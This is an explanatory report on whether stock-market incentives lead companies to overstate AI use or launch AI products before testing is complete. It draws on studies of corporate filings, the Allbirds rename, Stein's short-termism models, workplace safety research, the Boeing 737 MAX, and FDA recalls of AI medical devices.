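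| Passages on AI in actual use, per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3-fold |
| Share of AI passages on actual use | 25.76% | 13.45% | |

Someone who took the growth in AI wording as growth in AI use would have overestimated the growth in use by a factor of almost two. Even among passages from the same sector and type of filing, the share fell by 13.4 percentage points (margin of error about 6 to 21), so the fall is not a result of different industries or types of filing entering the data.

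Few AI passages made promises that companies could later break. Plans made up 7% of AI passages in the first period and 6% in the second, and pilot projects almost none in either. About 89% of the growth came from passages that did not describe actual use, mostly ones that were general or unclear. Some of these warn of risks, which companies are unlikely to publish to raise their share price. Karasan calls the pattern dilution and distinguishes it from AI washing, because reports of actual use also rose.

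In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages on actual use stayed at about 9 before rising to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Companies may have talked about AI first and put it into use a year later, which would be a less cynical explanation than Li's. The pattern would also fit companies hurrying to make their words true. The filings are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they contain only what companies chose to report, and several passages may describe the same system.

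Filings and earnings calls also differ in tone. Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hype or Reality?*, report that the number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release, and that most were positive. Managers are more likely to try to impress investors on a call than in a legal document, so Karasan's results probably understate how much promotional talk investors heard.

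### Changing the company's name

On 15 April 2026, Allbirds, a wool shoe maker once worth $4 billion, announced a move into AI computing. It had already sold its footwear business for $39 million and was days from closing down. According to Fortune (2026), it had lined up $50 million in funding and planned to rename itself NewBird AI. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026) reports that its shares ended the day up 582%.

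The 582% jump was far too big to be chance. It was almost fifty times the standard deviation of daily returns for even the most volatile tenth of US shares in Kothari and Warner's data. But investors learned at the same time that the company was moving into AI and that it would stay in business. For a company about to close, the news that it would survive could be worth a lot by itself.

The later share price suggests that little of the gain was justified. The shares fell by more than 35% the next day (FashionUnited, *From shoe company to AI*). In June the company took the name Smartbird instead, hired a new chief executive and doubled its financing to $100 million, though it still had no customers or data centres (Constantin, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, 2026). The shares jumped again, by 39% (wallstreetONLINE, *Dieser Ex-Börsenliebling verkauft sein Geschäft*, 2026).

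By 1 September the company's shares were trading at around $2.50 (Piancey, 2026, *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying*), 90% below the April peak of just over $24 and back where they had been before the announcement. Anyone who bought at the close on 15 April and held until then lost about 85%. The company had more financing in September than in April and was still pursuing the same plan, so its survival can't have been worth nearly what investors had paid.

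Companies have profited from fashionable names before. Dellinger (2026) recalls in *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There* that an iced tea company's shares rose by almost 400% when it added "Blockchain" to its name during the cryptocurrency boom. The best-known study, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), examined companies that changed to internet-style names in the late 1990s. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the returns were large regardless of how involved the company was with the internet.

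Allbirds lost its gain in under five months, but the dot-com gains did not fade in the period that Cooper and colleagues examined. The name changes they studied came before the crash of 2000, so the finding shows only that such a gain can last during a boom.

Li's 0.2%, not 74% or 582%, is the more relevant figure for an established company that talks about AI but keeps its name and customers. Companies that rename themselves after a new technology are often small or failing, and journalists write about the ones whose shares soar. The renamings still show that investors will sometimes pay a great deal for an AI business that doesn't exist yet. Smartbird's shareholders paid for a plan, and as of September the company had put no AI system into use.

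## Why would managers launch too early for a short-lived gain?

A share price gain that fades within a year still benefits a manager who will sell shares, raise money or fight off a takeover before then. Economists call the problem short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to raise the current share price or earnings. In theory, the temptation can persist even when investors fully understand it. There is good evidence that executives act on it in ways that sacrifice little long-run value, such as timing news releases, but much less evidence that they launch products early because of it.

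### Stein's models of short-termism

*Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, by the economist Jeremy Stein (1988), considers shareholders who know less about a company than its managers do. If profits dip temporarily, these shareholders may undervalue the company, and a raider may then buy it for less than it is worth. Managers who fear this keep current profits up at the expense of the company's long-term interests. How much they do this depends partly on how much they want to stay in control and how much the raider knows about the company.

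Managers may launch too early even if investors learn to see through the tactic. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) assumes that investors are fully rational and still finds that managers sacrifice long-run value.

In this second model, a company's earnings have a lasting part and a part that comes from the year's luck, and nobody can observe the two separately. Managers can also raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by spending less on looking after clients. Each extra dollar they borrow costs more of next year's earnings, because they give up the least profitable projects first and then better ones. Investors see the total earnings but not the borrowing.

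Investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Suppose each extra dollar of reported earnings raises their forecast for every future year by α dollars. If investors discount the future at a rate r, the company's value then rises by α ÷ r dollars. Managers sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keep the rest. They go on borrowing until:

next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r)

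If managers sell no shares, the cost is 1 + r, which is just the normal return for waiting a year, and they give up no worthwhile projects. If r is 10%, α is 0.2 and managers sell a tenth of their shares, the cost is about $1.47. Managers then give up projects that would return up to 47%, although shareholders would benefit from any return above 10%. The fraction π can also represent the chance of a takeover or the company's need to sell new shares.

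Investors work out how much managers borrow and allow for it, but managers are still under pressure to borrow. Suppose investors expect $10 million of borrowing and one manager decides to stop. The company reports $10 million less than expected, investors conclude that the business itself has got worse, and with the figures above, the company's value falls by $20 million. Shareholders would do better if no manager borrowed, but no manager wants to be the first to stop. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off.

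Testing an AI system resembles the spending that managers cut in the model. It costs money now, its benefits come later, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company did six weeks of it or six months. The model fits the launch less well, because a launch often costs money and lowers current earnings. Bebchuk and Stole (1994) show in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment* that managers with short-term aims invest too little where investors can't see the investment, and too much where investors can see it but can't judge how productive it is. Investors can easily see an AI launch but have trouble judging its value, so the two results together predict too many launches and too little testing.

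The theory fits the near-zero average returns in the event studies, because investors may already expect companies to rush out AI products and react only to a delay. This also makes the theory hard to refute. Stein warns that accounting data will miss much short-termism, because managers are least likely to cut the spending that accounts show clearly.

### The deploy-or-wait calculation

A simple calculation shows when a price gain is big enough to matter. All its figures are invented. A manager must decide whether to launch a diagnostic tool now or finish testing it first, and launches early if:

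L × g + (1 − L) × (B − s × p × H) > 0

- L is the weight that the manager puts on today's share price, from 0 to 1.
- g is the temporary gain in the company's value from launching now.
- B is the extra profit from launching sooner.
- p is the added chance of a serious failure because testing is incomplete.
- H is the total harm if that failure happens.
- s is the share of the harm that the company pays for.

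Suppose L is 0.3, B is $5 million, p is 0.04, H is $1 billion and s is 0.2. Launching early earns the company $5 million in profit, but the added risk has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.04 × $1 billion = $8 million. The company therefore expects to lose $3 million in the long run. The manager weights this loss by 0.7, so it counts as $2.1 million, and the manager waits if the share price doesn't react.

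With a price gain of $60 million, the first term is $18 million and the total is $15.9 million, so the manager launches. But $60 million is 1.2% of the value of a $5 billion company, far more than the average gain in the European event studies. A gain of $10 million, or 0.2%, is close to what Li found for a large increase in AI talk, and it is still just enough for the manager to launch.

| Temporary gain (g) | Total | Decision | Added chance of failure for which the gain changes the decision |
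|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2.1 million | Wait | None |
| $10 million | +$0.9 million | Launch | 2.5% to 4.6% |
| $60 million | +$15.9 million | Launch | 2.5% to 15.4% |

Below 2.5%, the company launches early regardless of the share price, because the extra profit exceeds its share of the expected harm. Above the top of each range, the risk deters the manager despite the gain. A small market reward can therefore change only fairly close decisions, and it won't lead a manager to launch something that would probably do the company serious harm.

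It is hard to estimate g, the difference between today's share price if the company launches and today's price if it waits. Event studies miss any fall in price that launching avoids, which is part of g. But a manager has little reason to hurry if they will still hold their shares next year and investors would pay the same premium then for a properly tested product.

The sums are also small for the person deciding. A manager who owns 0.1% of the company would gain the equivalent of $15,900 in the $60 million case and $900 in the $10 million case. Few people would knowingly risk a disaster for that, and the formula leaves out the dismissal, disgrace and guilt that could follow. If the stock market does hurry launches, it is more likely because managers stand to gain larger rewards, such as keeping a job or raising capital, or because they think p is close to zero.

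### Evidence on managers' motives

Companies pay executives partly in shares that they can sell only after a set date, when the shares "vest". Boards usually fix these dates years before anyone knows what news there will be, so researchers can use them to separate cause from coincidence. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, used them to predict when US chief executives would sell.

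In months when chief executives' shares and options vested, companies published 20% more news whose timing managers control, such as product announcements, and less in the months just before and after. Only good news increased. Each item published in a vesting month raised the share price by 0.40% over 16 days but by only 0.25% over 31 days, and chief executives typically sold five days after the news. With $5.26 million of shares and options vesting in an average year, a 0.40% rise is worth $21,040. The researchers don't regard this as a major conflict between executives and shareholders, because the sum is tiny compared with the value of a company.

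This is strong evidence that executives time announcements for their own benefit, and the gain is similar in size to the one in the invented example. But executives can legally move a press release by a few weeks at almost no cost, so they may have done so without engineers shipping the product any sooner.

Vesting is also linked to costlier decisions, though the effects are small. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) found that companies were 1.2 percentage points more likely to buy back their own shares in a month when one standard deviation more of the chief executive's shares and options vested, from a base of 24.5%. They were also slightly more likely to make acquisitions. Returns in the years after these buybacks and acquisitions were lower when more equity had vested, which suggests that the executives had not been acting for the long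 run.

One of their cases looks a lot like a premature launch. In June 2012 Bazaarvoice bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Executives had written internally that the purchase would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they had reason to expect a legal challenge. The share price rose above $20, and officers and directors sold $90 million of stock before the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal, seven months after the purchase. The price eventually fell below $7.

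The evidence specific to AI is about what executives say. Li looked at the fifth of chief executives in the sample whose wealth was most sensitive to the share price. Two quarters after ChatGPT's release, they began to talk significantly more about AI, but their companies didn't hire more AI staff to match. This sensitivity is an imperfect measure of short-termism, because an executive with a large holding who can't sell for ten years should dislike a gain that reverses within a year.

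Managers also face pressure from rivals. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Zeyang Ju of the University of Kentucky measures this pressure by adding up competitors' research spending over five years, giving more weight to close competitors, and dividing the total by the company's own. The sample covers 3,862 US companies between 2011 and 2023. Ju also ranks each company against its peers from one to ten on how much it says about its AI investment and on how many AI-skilled staff it has.

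When pressure was one standard deviation higher, the gap between the two rankings widened by about 0.8 of a rank toward overstatement. Companies under pressure also invested more in AI, but their claims grew faster. A company with little research of its own automatically scores as being under heavy pressure, and it may exaggerate simply because it does little research. Ju partly addresses this problem by using tax credits that raised research spending at rivals in other states, and the result holds. The result shows that competition encourages exaggeration, but it does not measure how well the companies tested their systems.

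Surveys provide direct evidence of this pressure, but their sponsors sell AI software or advice. *AI Radar 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, covers 640 chief executives. Half of them think their job depends on integrating AI successfully in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). More than half of the other executives surveyed think the chief executive or the board should resign if a weak AI strategy costs the company market share. Most executives value their jobs far more than a 0.2% rise in the share price.

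Investors may expect returns sooner than the executives they invest in. Teneo, which advises chief executives, surveyed more than 350 heads of listed companies and 400 institutional investors. Over half of the investors expected new AI projects to pay off within six months, which is too short for a year-long medical trial. Only 16% of the heads of large companies thought a payoff that soon was achievable.

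The AI software company Dataiku surveyed 900 chief executives with the Harris Poll. Fast Company Middle East reports that 72% of those in the US felt pressure from their boards to prove that AI was producing results. According to Tech Observer's *CEOs fear AI failures could cost jobs*, confidence in deploying AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, fell from 41% to 31% in a year. Yet 83% of chief executives planned to put agents into full production in 2026. Of the survey's results, this looks most like haste, although the executives may have doubted the agents' profitability more than their safety.

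Other answers suggest less pressure. In the Dataiku survey, 65% worried more about investing too much in AI than about being left behind, and 80% thought their job was at risk if AI failed, which gives them a reason to test it. BCG's *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night but It Should* (2026) ranks getting value from AI ninth among eleven sources of stress, well below meeting the board's expectations, though the two may overlap if those expectations include AI.

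### Talking, launching and overselling

A manager who wants the share price gain can talk about AI without launching anything, launch a system early, or oversell a system that is already in use. Talk alone doesn't put an untested system into use, but overselling can be as dangerous as an early launch. Suppose a company has properly tested its X-ray software as a second opinion for radiologists, then tells investors and hospitals that the software can read images without a radiologist. If hospitals believe the claim, they will use the software in a way nobody has tested, and there will be no new launch for a regulator to notice.

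A cynical manager often does better to talk about AI without launching it. If talk alone could produce the $60 million gain in the invented example, the manager would get the full $18 million of weighted benefit and avoid the $2.1 million weighted loss from launching. Talk is the better choice whenever the share price is the only reason to launch early, unless empty talk produces a smaller gain or carries a penalty. In the example, the manager prefers to launch if the gain from talk is at least $7 million smaller than the gain from launching.

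Managers are therefore likely to talk about AI instead of deploying it when outsiders can't check, as with back-office software or vague plans, or when the managers need a high share price only briefly. The second case would explain why Li found so much AI talk, and no extra hiring, just before share sales. Launching becomes more attractive when customers can see whether a product exists. But if they can't also check that it is safe, the manager has little reason to test it. A hospital, for example, will notice if the diagnostic tool it ordered never arrives, but it can't easily tell how often the tool misses a tumour.

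A public promise can pressure a manager to launch too early. Suppose a manager says in March that the tool will be live in September, and the company's value rises by $60 million. By August, testing is behind schedule. Launching on time will not raise the value further, but admitting to a delay could erase the $60 million gain. The manager therefore faces the same calculation as before, with g at $60 million, and launches. The promise creates this pressure only if it names a date and a product that people can check, and if the manager still has shares or a job to lose in September. Even then, the company may be able to keep its promise by launching a limited version that does little harm.

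Most AI talk probably doesn't bind managers in this way, since Li found that it wasn't followed by more AI hiring. *Caught up in the AI rat race* suggests that some managers excuse their exaggerations by telling themselves that the capital they attract will let them catch up later. The newer version of that study, Ju's (2026) *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, gives little sign that they do catch up. It found that companies that overstated their AI investment raised more capital than their peers but did no better in their operations or in AI innovation. Nobody seems to have compared promised launch dates with test schedules, which would show directly how often a promise cuts testing short.

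### Is stock-market short-termism exaggerated?

Many economists think that managers who care about their company's share price will look after its long-run prospects, because the price already reflects them. Michael Jensen made this argument in 1986. He attributed short-sighted behaviour to managers who own too few shares, are paid to raise accounting profits, or misunderstand what investors value. He pointed out that share prices tended to rise when companies announced more capital spending, and that investors paid high prices for young biotechnology companies that were losing money. Recent survey answers fit this view. In BCG's *Building Investor Confidence in AI Strategy*, 54% of investors put long-term growth among their top five criteria, more than chose any other feature of a company.

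Stein replies that a price rise on investment news doesn't prove that managers invest enough. If managers reject every project that returns less than 47%, investors will welcome the news that one has passed, and they will welcome it more when short-termism is worse. We also can't infer much about mature companies from biotechnology start-ups. Investors learn little from a start-up's current earnings, so its managers have little reason to inflate them.

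Sceptics also see pressure from shareholders as useful discipline. Managers complain about it, and *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* quotes Daniel Vasella, the former head of the drug company Novartis, on "the domination of making the quarter". But managers would also complain if shareholders were stopping them from wasting money. Investors who demand results could stop a chief executive who is too enthusiastic about AI from deploying it everywhere. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) develops the idea that cuts that look short-sighted can signal something about the company that investors couldn't otherwise see.

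The sceptics are persuasive about how much shareholders lose, because the measured effects of vesting are small, but they are less persuasive about safety. Terry (2022) finds that short-term pressure makes the US economy poorer, even though it restrains managers who would spend too much on research, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company. Testing is similar because shareholders pay for it and patients benefit. In the invented example, if the added chance of failure is 2% and the manager ignores today's share price, launching early earns the company $1 million on average after its share of the harm, and leaves everyone else with an expected $16 million of harm.

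## Are products less safe when companies answer to the stock market?

Products are probably somewhat less safe when companies answer to the stock market, but the best evidence is about worker safety. The evidence on AI products can't separate the effect of investor pressure from that of company size. Managers have the same reason to cut spending on worker safety as on product testing, and worker safety is easier to study because US companies have to report injuries to the government in a standard form.

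### Injuries, violations and deaths at work

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked at how companies behave around the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish. A company's shares can fall sharply when it misses a forecast. eBay's fell 22% when it missed by one cent, according to their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A company that barely meets its forecast is more likely than others to have strained to do so.

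UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study by Caskey and Ozel of 868 companies, using more than 35,000 yearly injury records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. The median workplace reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees when its parent company met its earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, compared with 3.69 at all other companies, including those that missed. After controlling for other factors, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher at the companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts.

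At these companies, injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and supervision. Strong demand could explain the first pattern without investor pressure, since a rush of orders both lifts profits and tires workers, but it doesn't explain the spending cuts as easily. The gap was smaller where injuries cost the employer more because of strong unions, high insurance premiums or government customers who check safety records. The deploy-or-wait calculation predicts the same pattern, because a stock price gain changes fewer decisions when the company pays for more of the harm.

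Employees can complain or leave, but patients and passengers are more like a factory's neighbours, who have no contract with it and may not know that anything is wrong. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were close to their profit forecast than when they were far from it in either direction.

These studies compare listed companies with one another. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) tests whether being listed matters by following 4,257 US coal mines, some of which moved between private and listed owners. Federal inspectors visit every mine several times a year and rate how likely each safety violation is to cause an accident. When a mine came under a listed owner, violations in the least likely category rose by 57%, while those in the more likely categories did not clearly change. Coal output per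 hour rose by 13.2%. Listed owners apparently took on risks that seldom cause accidents, and the harm from an undertested AI system also comes from risks that seldom materialize.

Deaths rose too, by 0.097 per mine per year, more than four times the sample average of 0.022. That estimate is hard to believe as a general effect of listing. Listed companies owned the mine in 22% of the yearly records, so an extra 0.097 deaths per year at each of their mines would account for nearly every death in the sample. The estimate may hold for the mines that changed hands, or it may be too high. The result for violations is more credible, though Gilje and Wittry could not assign listing at random.

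They also offer two explanations, and only one involves stock market pressure for short-term profit. Risk and output increased only in years of falling coal prices, when shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management and managers have the most reason to squeeze out extra profit. But the increases also occurred only at mines near the company's headquarters. Private owners who live near their miners may protect them for personal reasons, while dispersed shareholders have no such ties. The owners of a private software company whose product is used in distant hospitals also lack those ties, so going public might make less difference there.

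Companies that leave the stock market provide similar evidence. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) followed workplaces from four years before to four years after an investment firm bought the listed company that owned them and took it off the market. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% of their earlier level, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. The fall was larger at companies that many analysts had followed. An earlier draft (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018) tied the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure, but the 2020 version calls that conclusion speculative. A buyout also changes a company's debts, staffing and management, and the executives interviewed for the study attributed the improvement to closer monitoring and a return to the core business.

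Market scrutiny can also protect people. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on their earnings calls. This seems to conflict with the buyout result, but both could be true if analysts notice bad safety records and also set profit targets that put pressure on safety. The protective effect is likely to be weak for AI products, since analysts can look up a company's injury rate but not how often its software misses a tumour.

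### Recalls and the Boeing 737 MAX

There is less research on product safety itself. Inverse's *Executives With Huge Pay Packages Preside Over More Product Recalls* reports a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, which found a strong correlation between large grants of stock options to chief executives and serious recalls. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It gains value as the share price rises, but it is worth nothing whether the share price stays just below the fixed price or falls far below it, so the holder has little to lose from a gamble. Founders and long-serving chief executives had fewer recalls, perhaps because they had more shares and more reputation at stake. But the correlation may also arise because fast-growing companies both grant more options and launch more products.

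The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a listed company putting unsafe automation into service. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a new flight-control program, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional software, not AI in the modern sense. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly, more than twenty times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

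*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the aircraft's crashes on faulty design, wrong assumptions about how fast pilots would react, production pressure and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. As quoted by Plane & Pilot, the committee found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule.

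The Boeing case is good evidence that commercial pressure can override safety work even in a heavily regulated industry, but it is weaker evidence about the stock market's role. A privately owned Boeing would still have had to compete with Airbus and would still have had customers waiting. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that lost the first aircraft, had ordered 201 of the new model in 2011, more than five years before regulators certified it.

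After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US securities regulator, the SEC, charged Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with negligently misleading investors. A month after the first crash, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through certification, although he knew of information that called this into question. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

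The case concerned what Boeing said, not how it designed or tested the aircraft, so it doesn't establish that concern for the share price led Boeing to rush the launch. But it suggests that a company with a valuable share price to defend has a reason to keep a faulty product in use after the first warning, a danger that the deploy-or-wait calculation leaves out. Of the 346 people killed in the two crashes, 157 died in the second. Nobody knows whether a more candid press release would have kept the second aircraft on the ground.

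### How AI medical devices reach patients

Medical devices offer the closest thing to a direct test of whether publicly traded companies sell less safe AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, so researchers can check which of those devices have been recalled.

Nearly all of these devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. The company doesn't have to test the new device prospectively, which would mean following patients from the moment it is used on them. The older device may itself have qualified by resembling a still older one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain. A separate route, De Novo, is for new kinds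 of device and requires independent proof that they are safe and effective.

A company that uses the 510(k) route can legally skip a clinical trial, which saves money and time. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies these devices, told MedTech Dive that clinical studies are "not required, and so people don't do it". Releasing a device without a trial isn't always premature. A program that measures the heart on a scan for a doctor to check may not need one, but a program that decides which stroke patients a specialist sees first probably does.

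Dai co-wrote the main study of who recalls these devices and why, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers checked the recall database for all 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by November 2024. They also sorted the devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial.

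Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and a delay or loss of function caused another 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Early recalls are consistent with products going on sale too soon, but they could also occur because companies watch new products more closely than old ones.

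Listed companies made 53.2% of the 950 devices (about 505) but had 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. Healthcare Brew misreported these figures, presenting "about 92%" for listed companies' devices and 53% for private companies' devices as if they were recall rates. In fact, 92% is listed companies' share of all recalls, and 53% is their share of all devices. Even if listed companies had made all 60 recalled devices, only about 12% of their devices would have been recalled.

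Lee and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic related to the odds of recall, meaning the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. Holding validation, medical specialty and period of clearance constant, the odds were 5.9 times as high for listed companies as for others (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (1.6 to 4.7). If the adjustments made no difference, an odds ratio of 5.9 would mean that listed companies recalled about 52 of their 505 devices (10%) and others about 8 of 445 (2%).

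Among the recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 77.7% of those from established listed companies and 96.9% of those from smaller listed ones. These percentages leave out the 890 devices that were not recalled, so they don't show whether listed companies validate their products less often. Private companies also had only 15 of the 182 recalls, so their 40% represents six cases at most.

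### Investor pressure or something else?

Lee and colleagues write that the higher odds for listed companies "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches" and call for more research. Dai told Healthcare Brew that investors want to see new AI devices cleared year after year. Investor pressure is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't test it, because it has no data on launch schedules, share prices or executives' pay.

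Higher sales are the most obvious rival explanation, because someone has to notice a fault before the product can be recalled. Suppose two devices are equally faulty, and each hospital using one has a 1% chance per year of spotting the fault and reporting it. The chance of at least one report within a year is about 10% if ten hospitals use the device and 95% if three hundred do. The more widely used device would look ten times as dangerous even though it is no worse. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for units sold or company size, and listed companies' share of recalled units suggests that they sell far more.

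Listed companies may also make more complicated machines. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list and separates standalone software from software built into equipment such as scanners. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the built-in systems and 2.1% of the standalone programs. A scanner can fail because of a faulty cable or cooling fan, which is unrelated to rushing AI to market.

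The two studies together allow a rough estimate of how much this could explain. If listed companies also made 53.2% of Ren and colleagues' devices, including every one built into a machine, and only hardware affected recalls, listed companies would have about 3.5 times the odds of recall. That is the most hardware alone could explain. It is below 5.9 but well inside the interval of 2.4 to 14.6. Combined with a difference in sales, hardware could account for the whole gap.

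Better reporting could also raise the recall count. Healthcare Brew notes that a recall can be anything from a quick software update to complete removal from the market. A large listed company has a department that tracks faults and files the paperwork, whereas a start-up might quietly send its customers a patch. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so such a patch would not appear in their data. But a listed company may also delay a recall for fear of hurting its share price, which would make its products look safer than they are, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

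The comparison group of unlisted companies probably contains fewer than a dozen recalled devices, and a few more would have lowered the odds ratio considerably. Being unlisted is also a poor proxy for being free from investor pressure. Many private makers of medical AI depend on venture capital, and a founder with nine months of cash left may be under more pressure to release a product quickly than the head of a profitable listed company.

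Among recalled devices, those from smaller listed companies were the least likely to have been validated. This favours the pressure explanation, because if only size mattered, these companies should look more like private ones. If the event studies are right that gains are concentrated among small companies, the market would also reward smaller listed companies most for an announcement. But small companies can less easily afford trials, and the comparison covers only recalled devices.

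### Does missing evidence lead to recalls?

The link between weak testing and recalls matters even if investors have nothing to do with it, but the 2026 study complicates the evidence for that link. Ren and colleagues' raw figures agree with those of Lee and colleagues. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing.

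The threefold gap shrinks once their model accounts for hardware and more than thirty other variables. For a typical radiology device built into equipment, with no recorded safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information is missing. The last two figures are about a third to a half higher than the first.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
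|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalls counted up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Weak clinical evidence | Odds × 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) if no validation reported | Rate × 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) if information missing |
| Listed manufacturer | Odds × 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) | Not studied |
| Software built into equipment | Not studied | Rate × 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) |

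Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is associated with a higher risk of recall, but the interval around their estimate includes the possibility of no effect. They counted a result as evidence of higher risk if the probability of higher risk in their model was at least 80%, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

Their method may also understate the effect of poor testing. It pulls small estimates towards zero to avoid false alarms when there are many variables and few recalls. It also holds constant the problems that users and manufacturers reported after the launch. If a company skips a trial, doctors then have trouble using the device, and the company recalls it for that reason, the model attributes the recall to the trouble rather than to the missing trial. The true effect of validation therefore probably lies between the raw and the adjusted figures.

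The most common problem, found in 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people used them in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. Overselling encourages this kind of use, but the data don't show how often it was the cause, because staff can also misuse a device that the company described accurately.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company can recall a product that hurt nobody, and a missed tumour may never lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The testing gap alone makes either proposal worth considering, whether or not the companies are publicly traded.

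### A design that could separate pressure from size

Ren and colleagues did not record who owned the manufacturers, so the listed-company result still rests on one study. Adding units sold, type of hardware and company revenue to that study would be an easy first step. If the odds ratio then fell from 5.9 to near 1, those factors would be enough to explain the result without investor pressure. If it stayed high, the cause would still be uncertain, because listed companies differ from private ones in ways that no database records.

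A better study would copy the coal research and follow the same devices as their makers join or leave the stock market. It would measure serious faults per thousand units in use, because total recalls rise with sales. Companies also tend to list when they are growing fast, so listing is not random. One remedy is to compare companies that listed with those that applied but withdrew because share prices in general had fallen. A market slump does not depend on the quality of a company's software, so it assigns companies to the two groups almost by chance.

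Even that would measure every effect of a stock-market listing, including new money and stricter accounting. Executives' vesting dates, which Edmans and colleagues used to study news releases, isolate the pressure better, because a company is the same size in the month when its chief executive's shares vest as in the month before. If devices launched around those dates had less clinical validation than the same company's other devices, or later had more faults per unit, differences in sales or hardware could not easily explain it.

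The small number of devices makes this hard to test with recalls. A researcher would need about 430 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the recall rate from 5% to 10%. The FDA's list held only 1,357 devices at a recent count, and few of those will have come out in a vesting month. Validation at launch would be a more practical outcome to study, because public summaries report it for most devices and it varies a great deal between them. It is also more closely tied to the decision whether to finish testing before launch.

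## Did investors' expectations hurry driverless cars and frontier AI models into use?

Investors' expectations probably helped hurry Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The other well-known cases also involved haste, but they don't establish that the stock market caused it. Uber and the AI developer Anthropic were not publicly traded when they made the decisions critics most object to.

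Unlike recall data, a case record sometimes shows who dropped a precaution and why. To be evidence of stock market pressure, it would have to show that investors expected something by a certain date, that the company shortened or skipped a safety step, and that it did so because of what investors expected. Even perfect records of these cases wouldn't show how often this happens, since investigators and journalists mostly looked into these companies because something had gone wrong.

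### Uber's test car

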